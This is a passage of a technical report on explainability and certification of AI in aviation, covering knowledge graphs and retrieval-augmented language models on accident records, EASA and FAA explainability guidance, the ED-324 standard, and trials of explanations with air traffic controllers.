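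The graph can be used to check other tools. In CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, project member Tomislav Radišić gives the example of a tool that reports a conflict when the facts in the graph suggest otherwise. For the conflict alert, the altitudes could contradict the tool in this way.

Because AISA is a hybrid, its explanations are faithful only up to the point where a learned module's output enters the graph. A chain that ends with "the conflict module estimates a probability of 0.85" doesn't tell the controller why the module gave that estimate. The project finished in November 2022, and CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, reports that the conflict module identified errors well but needed further research. Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues (2022) defined controllers' monitoring tasks in the graph and used simulations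 with people to compare human and artificial situation awareness. That comparison covers what the system notices and doesn't show whether its explanations help a controller.

Knowledge graphs can help diagnose faults. *Representing Time-Continuous Behavior of Cyber-Physical Systems in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) models an electro-hydraulic actuator that moves an aircraft's control surfaces. The graph links leaks and worn parts to their effects, up to the point where the actuator can no longer hold an accurate position. An engineer could follow these links back from an inaccurate position to its possible causes. The graph also distinguishes the actuator's active mode, in which restricted movement is a symptom of a fault, from its damping mode, in which restricted movement is normal.

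### When the graph supplies facts to a language model

A knowledge graph can also supply facts to a language model, a neural network that generates text. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software retrieves facts related to a question from the graph and gives them to the model, which writes the answer. The retrieved facts accurately show what the model received but not which facts it used, so they are only a partly faithful explanation. An engineer can test whether the model relied on a fact by changing it and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on that fact.

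Researchers have mostly tried knowledge graphs on accident and maintenance records. In *Knowledge Graph*, Agarwal, Gite and colleagues (2022) built a graph from 4,000 accident reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). An expert at the avionics manufacturer Honeywell supplied test cases, and the graph answered 83 of 120 queries correctly. The queries were already in the graph's formal query language, so the failures probably came from gaps in the graph rather than misunderstood questions.

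They then added a second system that answered questions from the text of the reports. With GPT-3 as the language model, the combined system was 29.3% more accurate than the graph system alone and 9.3% more accurate than GPT-3 alone, so GPT-3 did better than the graph system. But the combined system lists both answers, which gives it two chances to include the right one. Language models have also improved so much since then that the figures are a poor guide to what a graph would add now.

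*Building Trust in the Skies* (Iyengar, Tiselska and colleagues, 2026) uses 68,681 NTSB records from 1990 to 2025. The language model Llama-3 translates a user's question into a formal query. The interface shows this query with the answer, so an analyst who knows the query language can check the translation. Iyengar and colleagues report better accuracy than with language models alone but give no scores.

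Their own example shows how an answer can fail after a successful search. A user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles airport. The query appears to have filtered for both conditions and returned two records. But the records did not include the manufacturer and the location was blank, so the language model replied that it could not identify any such accidents.

A deeper problem is that the graph, as counted, probably consists of one small cluster per accident, with no path from one accident to another. It has 205,922 entities and 137,241 relationships. Each relationship can join at most two separate pieces of the graph, so the entities must form at least 205,922 − 137,241 = 68,681 pieces, which is exactly the number of records. An analyst could still filter by manufacturer, as in a spreadsheet, but could not trace a pattern through linked accidents. The software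 can flag likely duplicates, such as two entries for the same manufacturer, but a person has to merge them.

Ai, Karr and colleagues (2025) make a more careful comparison in *KEO*. They used short FAA incident records and tested three small language models that can run on local computers, which matters for sensitive aviation and military data. A larger model, GPT-4o, first extracted a graph from the records, in which each link is weighted by how often it occurs. In one example, "engine quit" has a link of weight 21 to frozen fuel-tank sumps and one of weight 8 to water in the fuel system.

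For each question, the software finds the most similar entities, adds their neighbours and keeps only the strongest links that connect each cluster without forming a loop. It then turns those links into text for the language model and adds summaries of the wider graph. This pruning can remove a relevant fact. For example, if the records also linked water to frozen sumps ten times, the three links would form a loop, and the software would drop the weakest, which is the direct link between water and engine failure.

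Ai and colleagues compared this method with ordinary text retrieval and with no retrieval. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The test included 83 dataset-wide questions, on topics such as recurring faults and seasonal trends, and 50 repair questions about how to deal with a specific problem.

| Language model | Questions | No retrieval | Text | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Dataset-wide | 3.70 | 4.12 | 4.31 |
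| Phi-4 | Dataset-wide | 3.68 | 3.90 | 4.09 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Dataset-wide | 3.39 | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-3 | Repair | 3.75 | 3.84 | 3.86 |
| Phi-4 | Repair | 4.01 | 4.17 | 3.96 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Repair | 3.70 | 3.72 | 3.68 |

The graph helped with dataset-wide questions but gave no clear benefit on repair questions, where a mechanic would need a specific instruction. A second judge model, Llama-3.3, also preferred the graph for dataset-wide questions and text retrieval for repairs.

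The dataset-wide scores are weak evidence of accuracy. The graph in this comparison came from only 100 records of one to three sentences each, which is very little data for identifying a seasonal trend. These questions also had no reference answers, so a judge could reward an answer for sounding broad and well organised. GPT-4o wrote the questions, built the graph and scored the answers. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that language models are unreliable judges and want people to take part in the evaluation. They suggest the method could also be used in defence, but tested it only on civil aviation records.

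### When the graph only words the explanation

Stored knowledge can also help explain a decision in a readable report after it has been made. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) uses a neural network to rank possible faults from sensor data. The system then looks up the most likely ones in a knowledge base of failure modes, which describes how each fault arises, how its effects spread and which sensors should respond. A language model uses this information, the network's probabilities and the unusual sensor readings to write a diagnosis, a physical explanation and maintenance advice.

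The explanation is not faithful to the network's decision. If the network identified a fuel leak from an irrelevant pattern in the data, the report could still correctly describe how fuel leaks affect an engine. The neural network chooses the candidate faults before the language model starts, although the paper presents the language model as reasoning from physical causes instead of statistical correlations. If the network leaves out the real fault, the language model can only choose among wrong ones.

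Such a report may be more useful as a check on the diagnosis. It compares the sensor readings with the expected effects of each fault, and a mismatch would give a mechanic a reason to doubt the network. The check is not fully independent, because the knowledge base comes from the same program that injected faults into the simulated aircraft. If that program misrepresents a fault, the training data and the explanation could contain the same error. Readings from real faulty aircraft would be a better test.

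### Wrong facts, missing facts and upkeep

The more triples a justification uses, the more likely it is to contain an error. The justification for the conflict alert uses 11. If 2% of the triples in the graph were wrong at random, about 20% of 11-triple chains would contain at least one error (1 − 0.98¹¹). The controller would still see a complete explanation with a source for every step in those cases.

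Automatic extraction from text is one cause of errors. Agarwal and colleagues' extraction models often missed specialist terms and relied on text patterns that may change in new reports. Software also has to recognise that "B737-800" and "Boeing 737-800" are the same type of aircraft. Iyengar and colleagues flag two names as a match when their similarity score reaches 0.8. A threshold like this may also match "737-800" with "737-900", which are different types.

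Correct facts can also combine to give a false answer. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, one triple links an accident to "directional control" and a second links "directional control" to "not attained". If the pilot in another accident used directional control incorrectly, both accidents would link to the same "directional control" entity, which would link to both reasons. A query could then return either reason for either accident. Giving each finding its own entity, like Encounter E in the conflict graph, would prevent this.

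Air traffic facts also go out of date quickly. *Knowledge Graph Lakehouse* (2026) notes that Europe has tens of thousands of flights a day and that its air traffic data comes from many different, continuously updated sources. If a controller reroutes Flight 202 and the graph still contains the old route, the software will produce a valid chain for a crossing that will not happen. An investigator would need a copy of the graph as it stood at the time of the alert, because later updates could erase the facts behind it.

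People have to do much of the work of maintaining knowledge graphs. *Semi-Automated Knowledge Engineering and Process Mapping for Total Airport Management* (2026) reports that workshops and interviews with experts are slow and expensive, and that airport organisations define terms differently and may withhold details. Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank (2025) at the German Aerospace Center are building a linked database of aviation regulations, described in *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification*. They expect human checking to take extremely high effort, so each entry records whether a person has verified it, and they are trying random spot checks. Spot checks can estimate how many entries are wrong, but an engineer relying on a particular rule still has to check that rule.

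### EASA's proposed guidance on symbolic AI

*Symbolic AI* reasons from explicit facts and rules. Waller's EASA slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, define it as solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base. EASA (2026) added symbolic AI to the scope of its guidance in proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on AI. *Hybrid AI* combines symbolic reasoning with machine learning, as AISA does.

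EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from ordinary rule-based software, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog summary of the paper's opening chapters. Programmers write every rule of ordinary software into the code, whereas symbolic AI uses a reasoning engine to draw inferences from a separate knowledge base. Its developers therefore also have to show that the knowledge is correct, complete and representative.

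The same conflict alert could therefore need different evidence depending on how developers build it. The 5-mile rule would go through the conventional software process if it were written as a single line of code, but would probably count as AI if it were stored as a fact in a graph. The distinction is reasonable because most of a graph-based system's behaviour, like a neural network's, comes from what developers load into it.

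Unlike a neural network's parameters, the facts in a knowledge graph are readable, so an engineer can check each one against its source. Checking that the graph is complete is harder. To find a crossing missing from the graph, engineers would have to compare it with something external, such as recorded traffic.

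## What developers, certifiers and accident investigators need explained

Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, has nine objectives for what people other than the end user need explained. These objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-09, cover development and post-operations explainability. Ten more, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover explanations for pilots, controllers and other end users.

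### EASA's nine objectives

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than the end user who needs explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise |
| EXP-02 | State what each of them needs explained to support development and learning assurance |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document explanation methods that meet those needs |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to show a level of confidence in its outputs |
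| EXP-05 | Design it to check that its inputs stay within the ODD |
| EXP-06 | Design it to check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Design it to check that confidence stays within a specified level |
| EXP-08 | Include the results of these three checks in the recorded data |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

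Only the first three are about explanation methods like those in the earlier sections. The other six are about monitoring and recording, which can show whether a system was working as approved but not why it produced a particular output.

Under EXP-03, an explanation can be global or local. EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to use global explanations. It says local ones can be simple enough for people with no training in machine learning, but that may be optimistic. A reader who did not know about baselines would have thought the two SHAP explanations of the conflict alert contradicted each other.

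EASA cites the methods in CoDANN II only as illustrations, because they apply mainly to image networks. The applicant chooses the method, and none of the nine objectives sets a minimum fidelity. EASA is stricter about surrogate models that replace slow physics simulations. For those, the applicant should document the original simulation's accuracy, and identify and reduce the uncertainty that the surrogate adds. A similar objective would make sense for surrogates that explain neural networks, because they could mislead a certifier in the same way.

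### The three goals of an explanation

Under EASA's anticipated means of compliance for EXP-02, explanations should at least support three goals: a stronger link between inputs and outputs, the detection of residual bias, and the absence of unintended behaviours.

The input-output link partly makes up for the missing trace from requirements to code. For the conflict alert, an engineer would want to know that the score never falls when two aircraft are due to pass closer together. The network has only two inputs, so the engineer can check this directly by running it at every tenth of a mile up to 20 miles and every tenth of a minute up to 15 minutes. A computer can run these 30,351 cases quickly, and they give an almost complete picture of the model without LIME or SHAP. A camera image has far too many pixels for this approach, so engineers depend more on explanation methods for image models.

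Residual bias is a systematic error that remains after training. For example, the network might score encounters too low on routes that were rare in its training data. Engineers who suspect this can check by comparing test results route by route. Explanation methods are more useful when nobody suspects the cause, as with the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

EASA wants engineers to look for bias in the trained model, the inference model or both. The inference model is the version that runs in service, after engineers have converted it for the computer on the aircraft or on the ground. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that differences between the training and in-service environments can introduce subtle discrepancies. For example, if an alert requires a score of at least 0.5 and rounding during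 conversion lowers the score from 0.505 to 0.495, the inference model won't give the alert, but an explanation of the trained model would still describe it.

The third goal is the hardest to reach. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out that engineers learn almost nothing about a neural network by checking whether tests have executed all of its code. Every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. LIME and SHAP do not solve this problem, because they describe only the cases that someone chooses to examine. A formal proof can cover every case, as Boniol and colleagues showed with their decision diagrams for ACAS Xu, but only for the properties that engineers thought to specify.

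### Why learning assurance comes first

EASA makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability. Without confidence in a model's performance, it considers explainability "impractical".

If the conflict alert missed one real conflict in five, a certifier would reject it because of its test results, however well an engineer could explain the misses. Explanations also become less useful when a model performs poorly. Narayan and Martin found that SHAP located spacecraft faults less often when the detector was weaker.

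EASA also expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, so each depends on the other. This need not be circular, because engineers can first measure performance on data the model has not seen, which requires no explanation, and then use explanations to look for faults that don't show up in the averages. EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make the inner workings of a complex model transparent enough.

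According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects extra safety measures where full insight into a model is not possible. For instance, the developer of the conflict alert could run a conventional 5-mile alarm alongside the network. An applicant can therefore partly make up for a weak explanation, but not for missing data or poor test results. EASA expects the amount of explanation to depend mainly on how critical the system is, and less on how autonomous it is.

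### Confidence and monitoring in service

A network's score of 0.85 means 85% confidence only if the network is *calibrated*, meaning that about 85 of every 100 encounters with that score would become conflicts if nobody intervened. EXP-04 allows the applicant to base the indication on actual measurements or on an estimate of the uncertainty.

Calibration can fail when conditions differ from those in the training data, which is one reason for monitoring the inputs under EXP-05. The system should check both the range and the distribution of the inputs. If the conflict alert's ODD extends to 20 miles, a predicted miss distance of 25 miles is out of range, and software can flag it immediately. The software needs many encounters to detect a change in distribution, so it cannot warn the controller about the first few. Suppose 2% of the training encounters had less than two minutes to go, but 30%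 do in a new sector. Each encounter is within range, but the accuracy that engineers measured in testing no longer applies.

EXP-06 raises a different problem, because nobody knows the correct output at the time. For a conflict alert, it may never be known, because if the controller responds by turning one of the aircraft, nobody can observe how close they would have come. Engineers can estimate that distance with a trajectory predictor, but if that predictor also supplied the tool's inputs, it will repeat any error it made the first time.

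### What an investigator could learn from the recorded data

EXP-09 covers three uses of recorded data:

| Use | Who does it | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safe use | The organisation that operates the system | Collecting the system's parameters through an airline's flight data monitoring programme |
| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | Checking whether inputs in service have drifted away from the ODD |
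| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators, who aim to prevent further accidents and do not assign responsibility | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders |

Investigators should be able to use the records to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify any unexpected behaviour, and determine when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. This last task may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system also needs memory that can survive a crash, and tools for recovering data from that memory if it is damaged.

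Suppose two aircraft pass 4.6 miles apart in a sector that requires 5, and the conflict alert gives no warning. The log shows that 3 minutes earlier the network received a distance of 4.6 miles and returned a score of 0.40. This is odd because 0.40 is lower than the network's scores at both 4 miles (0.85) and 6 miles (0.45).

The investigator can use the log to rule out several causes. Radar tracks confirm the 4.6 miles, so the trajectory predictor was right. The monitoring results show that both inputs were within the ODD. The investigator then runs an exact copy of the network on the recorded inputs and gets 0.40 again, which makes a computer fault unlikely. Voice recordings and images of the screen show whether the controller had noticed the aircraft anyway.

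The log does not show why the network returned 0.40, but the investigator can look for the reason by running the copy on other inputs. Varying the distance might reveal that the score drops below 0.5 between 4.5 and 4.7 miles and rises above it on either side. SHAP could easily miss this dip. With the earlier baseline of 0.05, it would divide the remaining 0.35 between distance and time, which would explain what raised the score but not why it stayed below 0.5.

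The dip describes the fault but doesn't explain its cause, which might be a batch of mislabelled training encounters. The investigator would need the training data to find them. Under learning assurance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, developers document how they produced each version of a model, from raw data to finished network, so that engineers and auditors can find the cause of an anomaly. An investigator therefore depends on the developer keeping those records, and the model itself, for as long as the system is in service.

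Replaying a camera system takes much more storage. Two hours of uncompressed high-definition video at ten frames a second takes up about 450 gigabytes. Compression reduces this but also changes the pixels, which may change the network's output. If the recorder stores only the list of detected aircraft, the investigator cannot replay anything, and any aircraft the system missed will not be on the list.

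*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), by a French working group on certification, listed explaining an accident afterwards as an open challenge. EXP-09 covers the data an investigator would need for this, but not how to get from that data to an explanation.

### Which European documents are binding

The concept paper is guidance, so objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are not binding in themselves. However, EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for an individual project. An applicant may therefore have to meet these objectives before they become general rules.

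The EU AI Act is binding, but it affects aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's civil aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into account when it makes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. The duty falls on the Commission, not on aircraft makers, who continue to deal with the existing aviation authorities.

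The EU widened the duty in 2026. Article 108 had left out some of the Commission's powers to make aviation rules, and the amending law adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a website's guide to the law. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the law entered into force on 27 July 2026.

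EASA published its first proposal for turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules, notice of proposed amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's plan for this work is based on Issue 2, so the main change is in the status of the material, from guidance for early projects to proposed detailed specifications. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA itself considers the most significant change to be a single framework for trustworthy AI across all aviation sectors. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this framework into each sector's rules, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

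According to EASA slides about the proposal, it also moves a requirement on people's interaction with AI from the ethics objectives to the explainability objectives, and the issue of over-reliance to human factors. Both topics matter more to users than to investigators. The slides also quote the AI Act's requirement to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety. Examining the data complements the search for residual bias under EXP-02, because a network can learn a bias from data that looked balanced to the people who checked it.

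EASA published proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation. With advanced automation, the user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present to receive an explanation during the flight, any later explanation may have to rely on the recorded data alone. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still listed the document as proposed in early December 2026.

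*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that proposed Issue 3 still separates operational explainability from the kind developers need. It also describes the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. If engineers cannot trace an output to a requirement, they can at least show that it occurred within the declared limits. This check is weaker than real traceability. The missed alert at 4.6 miles would have passed it because the miss occurred within the ODD.

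Another proposal would let an applicant lower the assurance level by one step if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. It would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. Since EASA adjusts its explainability objectives to how critical a system is, a lower level could also leave the applicant with less to explain.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) sets out principles and plans, not detailed certification rules. One principle is to avoid personifying AI, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and develop a system. Another is to distinguish learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) explains that for learning AI the FAA would examine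 the learning mechanism, because it could not approve every new version of the model.

The FAA prefers to settle new questions in individual projects, through documents called issue papers. Collins Aerospace used this process for a level D function, a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company described the network's design and ODD, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then agreed how this evidence could satisfy its requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list explanations of individual recommendations among the evidence. This is only one low-risk function, but it suggests that an applicant can agree a means of compliance at level D without LIME, SHAP or similar methods.

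In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

| Characteristic | What it covers | Example for the conflict alert |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected ones in the data | Comparing scores with recorded conflicts |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside and outside the ODD | The score at 25 miles |
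| Expected error | The statistical error in use | The likely share of missed conflicts in new traffic |
| Confidence | How good an output is, as a number | Whether a score of 0.85 means 85% |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | An average fall of 0.20 per mile from 4 to 6 miles |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid inputs | The number of training cases near 4.6 miles |

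Engineers can measure all six without being able to interpret the network. Sensitivity comes closest to an explanation, since a gradient map or a LIME coefficient measures much the same thing. Checking sensitivity at short intervals would have revealed the dip at 4.6 miles, which the average over two miles hides.

The FAA is also studying *overarching properties*, a more general way of arguing for approval. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* lists them as intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that nothing in a system beyond its intended behaviour causes unacceptable harm. For a large network, this is more realistic than EASA's aim of no unintended behaviours, because the applicant can limit the effects of a behaviour nobody has found, for example with an independent alarm.

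### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE are writing a standard for machine learning (ED-324 in Europe, ARP6983 in the US) that could play the role DO-178C plays for ordinary software. It describes how to specify, train and verify a model, and how to show that the model still performs properly on its final hardware. Existing standards continue to cover the software and hardware themselves. An earlier report by the two bodies listed explainability among the gaps in current standards, because designers and users may find a model's behaviour hard to interpret or justify.

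The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning should follow by June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA will also begin with applications that have no machine learning at levels A and B. Better explanations alone would therefore not be enough to get a neural network approved if its failure could be catastrophic.

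EASA needs the draft in time for the rules that follow from the AI Act, while the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The FAA's objection affects how much explanations would count. Under a standard focused on the development process, developers can use explanations to show that they looked for faults during training. The FAA's approach depends more on measurements of the installed model, so explanations would have to add something those measurements miss.

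### What practitioners find missing

For *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, researchers at the University of the Witwatersrand interviewed six people, including a certification specialist, a system safety practitioner and a machine-learning engineer. All six considered explainability a concern, along with slow regulation, data assurance and in-service monitoring. They saw explainability as essential for confidence and acceptance by regulators.

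They mostly wanted evidence about data, including traceable datasets, transparent training records and validation in real operating conditions. One insisted that simulated data was not enough. They also described a shortage of verification tools and of people who understand both AI and certification. Oversight after a system enters service was another gap, and one participant proposed a continuing "assurance auditor" to fill it. The published results do not specify which explanation method would satisfy a certifier or how faithful it would have to be.

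Six people recruited through professional networks cannot represent the field, and none is listed as a regulator or an accident investigator. The researchers presented the work in October 2025, so the participants were probably judging the rules as they stood before NPA 2025-07.

EASA's advice to other regulators has a similar emphasis. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions for them to ask applicants. The questions about AI assurance cover how the applicant chose and labelled the data and verified the model. Explanations appear under the human role, alongside alerts, training and the user's ability to override the system. EASA expects authorities to receive information about a system's purpose, limits, assumptions and outputs, but a developer could supply much of that without explaining how the network works internally.

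## What pilots and air traffic controllers need, and what trials with them found

A pilot or controller has to decide whether to act on an AI system's output, sometimes within seconds, while an engineer or investigator can spend weeks studying a single strange one. EASA treats explanations for pilots and controllers as part of human factors, and expects the need for them to depend on how much of the task the system takes over.

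### Levels of AI

At Level 1 of EASA's scale, the user makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

| Level | Role of the system | Example | What the user needs explained |
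|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the user's existing work | A conflict probe that checks a planned climb | Nothing beyond what existing interface rules require |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | An adviser that proposes a diversion airport | Enough to judge the proposal |
| 2A | Carries out tasks from a fixed list | Automatic configuration of an aircraft for landing | What the system has decided or done |
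| 2B | Shares a goal with the user, and tasks can change hands | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
| 3A | Acts alone unless a person overrides it | Several drones under one person on the ground | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no end user | A fully autonomous flight | Nothing, because there is no end user |

Level 2B requires the most conversation. If a pilot under stress fixates on one plan, the system should be able to propose a better one and explain why, and the pilot should be able to reject it. EASA's 2026 version of the scale also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or influencing a decision.

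The conflict alert would probably count as Level 1A, because it resembles the conflict probe and leaves the controller's job unchanged. A developer could then build the alert on a large neural network without giving the controller any new explanation. When the alert sounds, the controller can check the two aircraft on the radar, so the lack of a new explanation is easier to defend than when the alert stays silent. The tool would move up to Level 1B if it also proposed a turn, and to Level 2 if the tool, rather than the controller, sent the turn to the aircraft.

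### Ten objectives for users' explanations

EASA uses five attributes to make explanations for users easier to assess: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Objectives EXP-11 to EXP-17 cover these attributes, and the last two objectives cover warnings from the system's monitors.

| Objective | Attribute | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-10 | All | State what needs explaining for each output that matters to the user's task |
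| EXP-11 | Understandability | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Relevance | Give users what they need to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate |
| EXP-13 | Level of abstraction | Match the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| EXP-14 | Level of abstraction | Let users adjust the detail, if the system allows customisation |
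| EXP-15 | Timeliness | Decide when the explanation will be available |
| EXP-16 | Timeliness | Let users ask for an explanation or for more detail |
| EXP-17 | Validity | Ensure that the explanation is valid |
| EXP-18 | Monitoring | Train users to respond when the system leaves its ODD or has low confidence |
| EXP-19 | Monitoring | Warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act |

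For relevance, EASA suggests six things that an explanation could contain:

- the goal of the decision
- the assumptions and context behind the training
- the reasoning, either as logic or as a weight for each factor
- the parts of the situation that the system took into account
- any trade-off between risk, cost and operational needs
- the sources of the data

LIME and SHAP show little more than the weight given to each input. A knowledge graph can record the sources, which matters if two pilots are relying on different weather reports. A readable model shows its trade-offs if its developers wrote them as rules. The developers have to supply the goal and the training context, which may fit better in a manual or a course than on a screen.

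EASA expects novices to need more detail than experts, and people in a hurry to need less. It also expects users who trust a system to accept a shorter explanation. Giving trusting users shorter explanations is risky, because those who trust the system too much would see the least evidence against it.

Training can reduce the need for explanations during a flight, because a pilot who has learned how a system works can often infer the reason for its behaviour without a message. EASA calls this "latent explainability". The system should still tell the crew before it takes an action that affects how they fly, such as lowering the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft handles. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can wait until afterwards.

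EXP-17 comes closest to requiring fidelity, meaning that an explanation matches the network's calculation, but EASA proposes no means of compliance for it. An applicant can test with pilots whether an explanation is clear, relevant, suitably detailed and well timed. Pilots cannot judge its fidelity, however, so a plausible but false explanation could do well on the other four attributes. Developers therefore have to test explanations against the model before pilots use them.

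### One diversion, two explanations

EASA lists a diversion adviser among its examples of Level 1B. A hypothetical flight shows how the attributes can conflict. An airliner is 90 minutes from its destination when fog closes the airport there. It has fuel for another two hours and needs 2,000 metres to land on a wet runway. The adviser compares three airports.

| Airport | Flying time | Runway | Conditions | Onward travel |
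|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | 70 minutes | 3,000 metres | Clear | Later flights by the same airline |
| Westport | 25 minutes | 2,600 metres | Crosswind of 18 knots | Coaches only |
| Eastham | 18 minutes | 1,700 metres | Wet | None |

In calm cruise the adviser recommends Northfield: "Northfield lets passengers continue their journeys and leaves 50 minutes of fuel on landing. Westport would leave 95." The crew can see that choosing Northfield gives up 45 minutes of fuel for the passengers' convenience. They have time to ask how old the weather reports are, or how bad the weather at Northfield would have to be for the recommendation to change. The explanation can be long, but it has to come before the aircraft turns.

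Suppose there is a smoke warning from the cargo hold at the same point in the flight. The adviser switches its recommendation to Westport: "Westport, 25 minutes. Eastham is 7 minutes closer, but its wet runway is 300 metres too short." The second sentence answers what will probably be the captain's first question, why the aircraft is not going to the nearest airport. It also includes the one limit the captain might decide to break, since running off the end of a runway may be better than seven more minutes with a fire. The comparison of onward travel would only distract the captain.

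The second message works because it contrasts two options. A chart of SHAP values for a dozen inputs would take longer to read and might compare Westport with an average airport that nobody is considering. Latent explainability helps too. If pilots have learned that a smoke warning makes the adviser rank airports by flying time and ignore onward travel, the sudden change from Northfield to Westport won't look like a fault.

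EASA's guidance on emergencies is not entirely consistent. Under EXP-13, users in time-critical situations need concise explanations, but under EXP-15 they neither need nor benefit from explanations in real time. The difference probably depends on whether the system or the user acts. A system that acts by itself can give its explanation afterwards, but the captain in this example has to decide and needs at least one reason to judge the advice by.

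### Three projects that tested explanations on controllers

The most detailed trials concern conflict resolution, where software proposes how to keep aircraft apart. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the main experiment of the European project MAHALO. The researchers recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32, because the data for the other two contained errors. Participants had 4 to 36 years of experience.

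Each controller first resolved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. The researchers used these solutions to prepare two kinds of advice, one matching the individual controller and one matching the group. A third kind came from a reinforcement-learning model designed to keep aircraft safely separated with little deviation from their routes, regardless of controllers' preferences. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine work and advised a turn for each conflict. They could accept or change the turn, and those in Sweden could also reject it.

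The advice came with three levels of explanation. The first was a line showing the new heading. The second added a diagram with red zones marking the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close together. The third added text giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering all nine combinations of advice and explanation in two traffic scenarios.

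ARTIMATION, another European project, used a genetic algorithm that scores sets of routes by the duration of any conflict, the length of the routes and the number of turns. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested it on 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students close to finishing their training. They compared three displays:

- A plain display showed the recommended routes and the instructions to give.
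- A heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the latest moment to act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for up to a minute, drew their own solution and answered questions. The researchers also recorded brain activity and interviewed the participants.

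The third project is Bluebird, a British partnership between the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents handle a simulated sector. Hawk, the rule-based agent mentioned earlier, decides one instruction at a time. Falcon looks for the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector, finds the traffic that restricts that route and the traffic that restricts those aircraft in turn, then optimises all their plans together.

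For both agents, the screen highlighted the aircraft that mattered to each decision and listed recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They report comments rather than scores and don't say how many controllers took part.

None of the three projects tested pilots or maintenance engineers, whom EASA also counts as users. The results may not apply to them, because a controller can compare advice with a radar picture of the whole sector, while a pilot or engineer may have no independent view of what the system is describing.

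### What controllers asked for

Bluebird's researchers chose their two displays after discussions with controllers. The displays show what controllers already ask about any aircraft: which other traffic restricts it and what the plan is. Procter and colleagues count the highlighted traffic as an explanation of how an agent reaches a decision, although it shows no weights and doesn't describe the algorithm.

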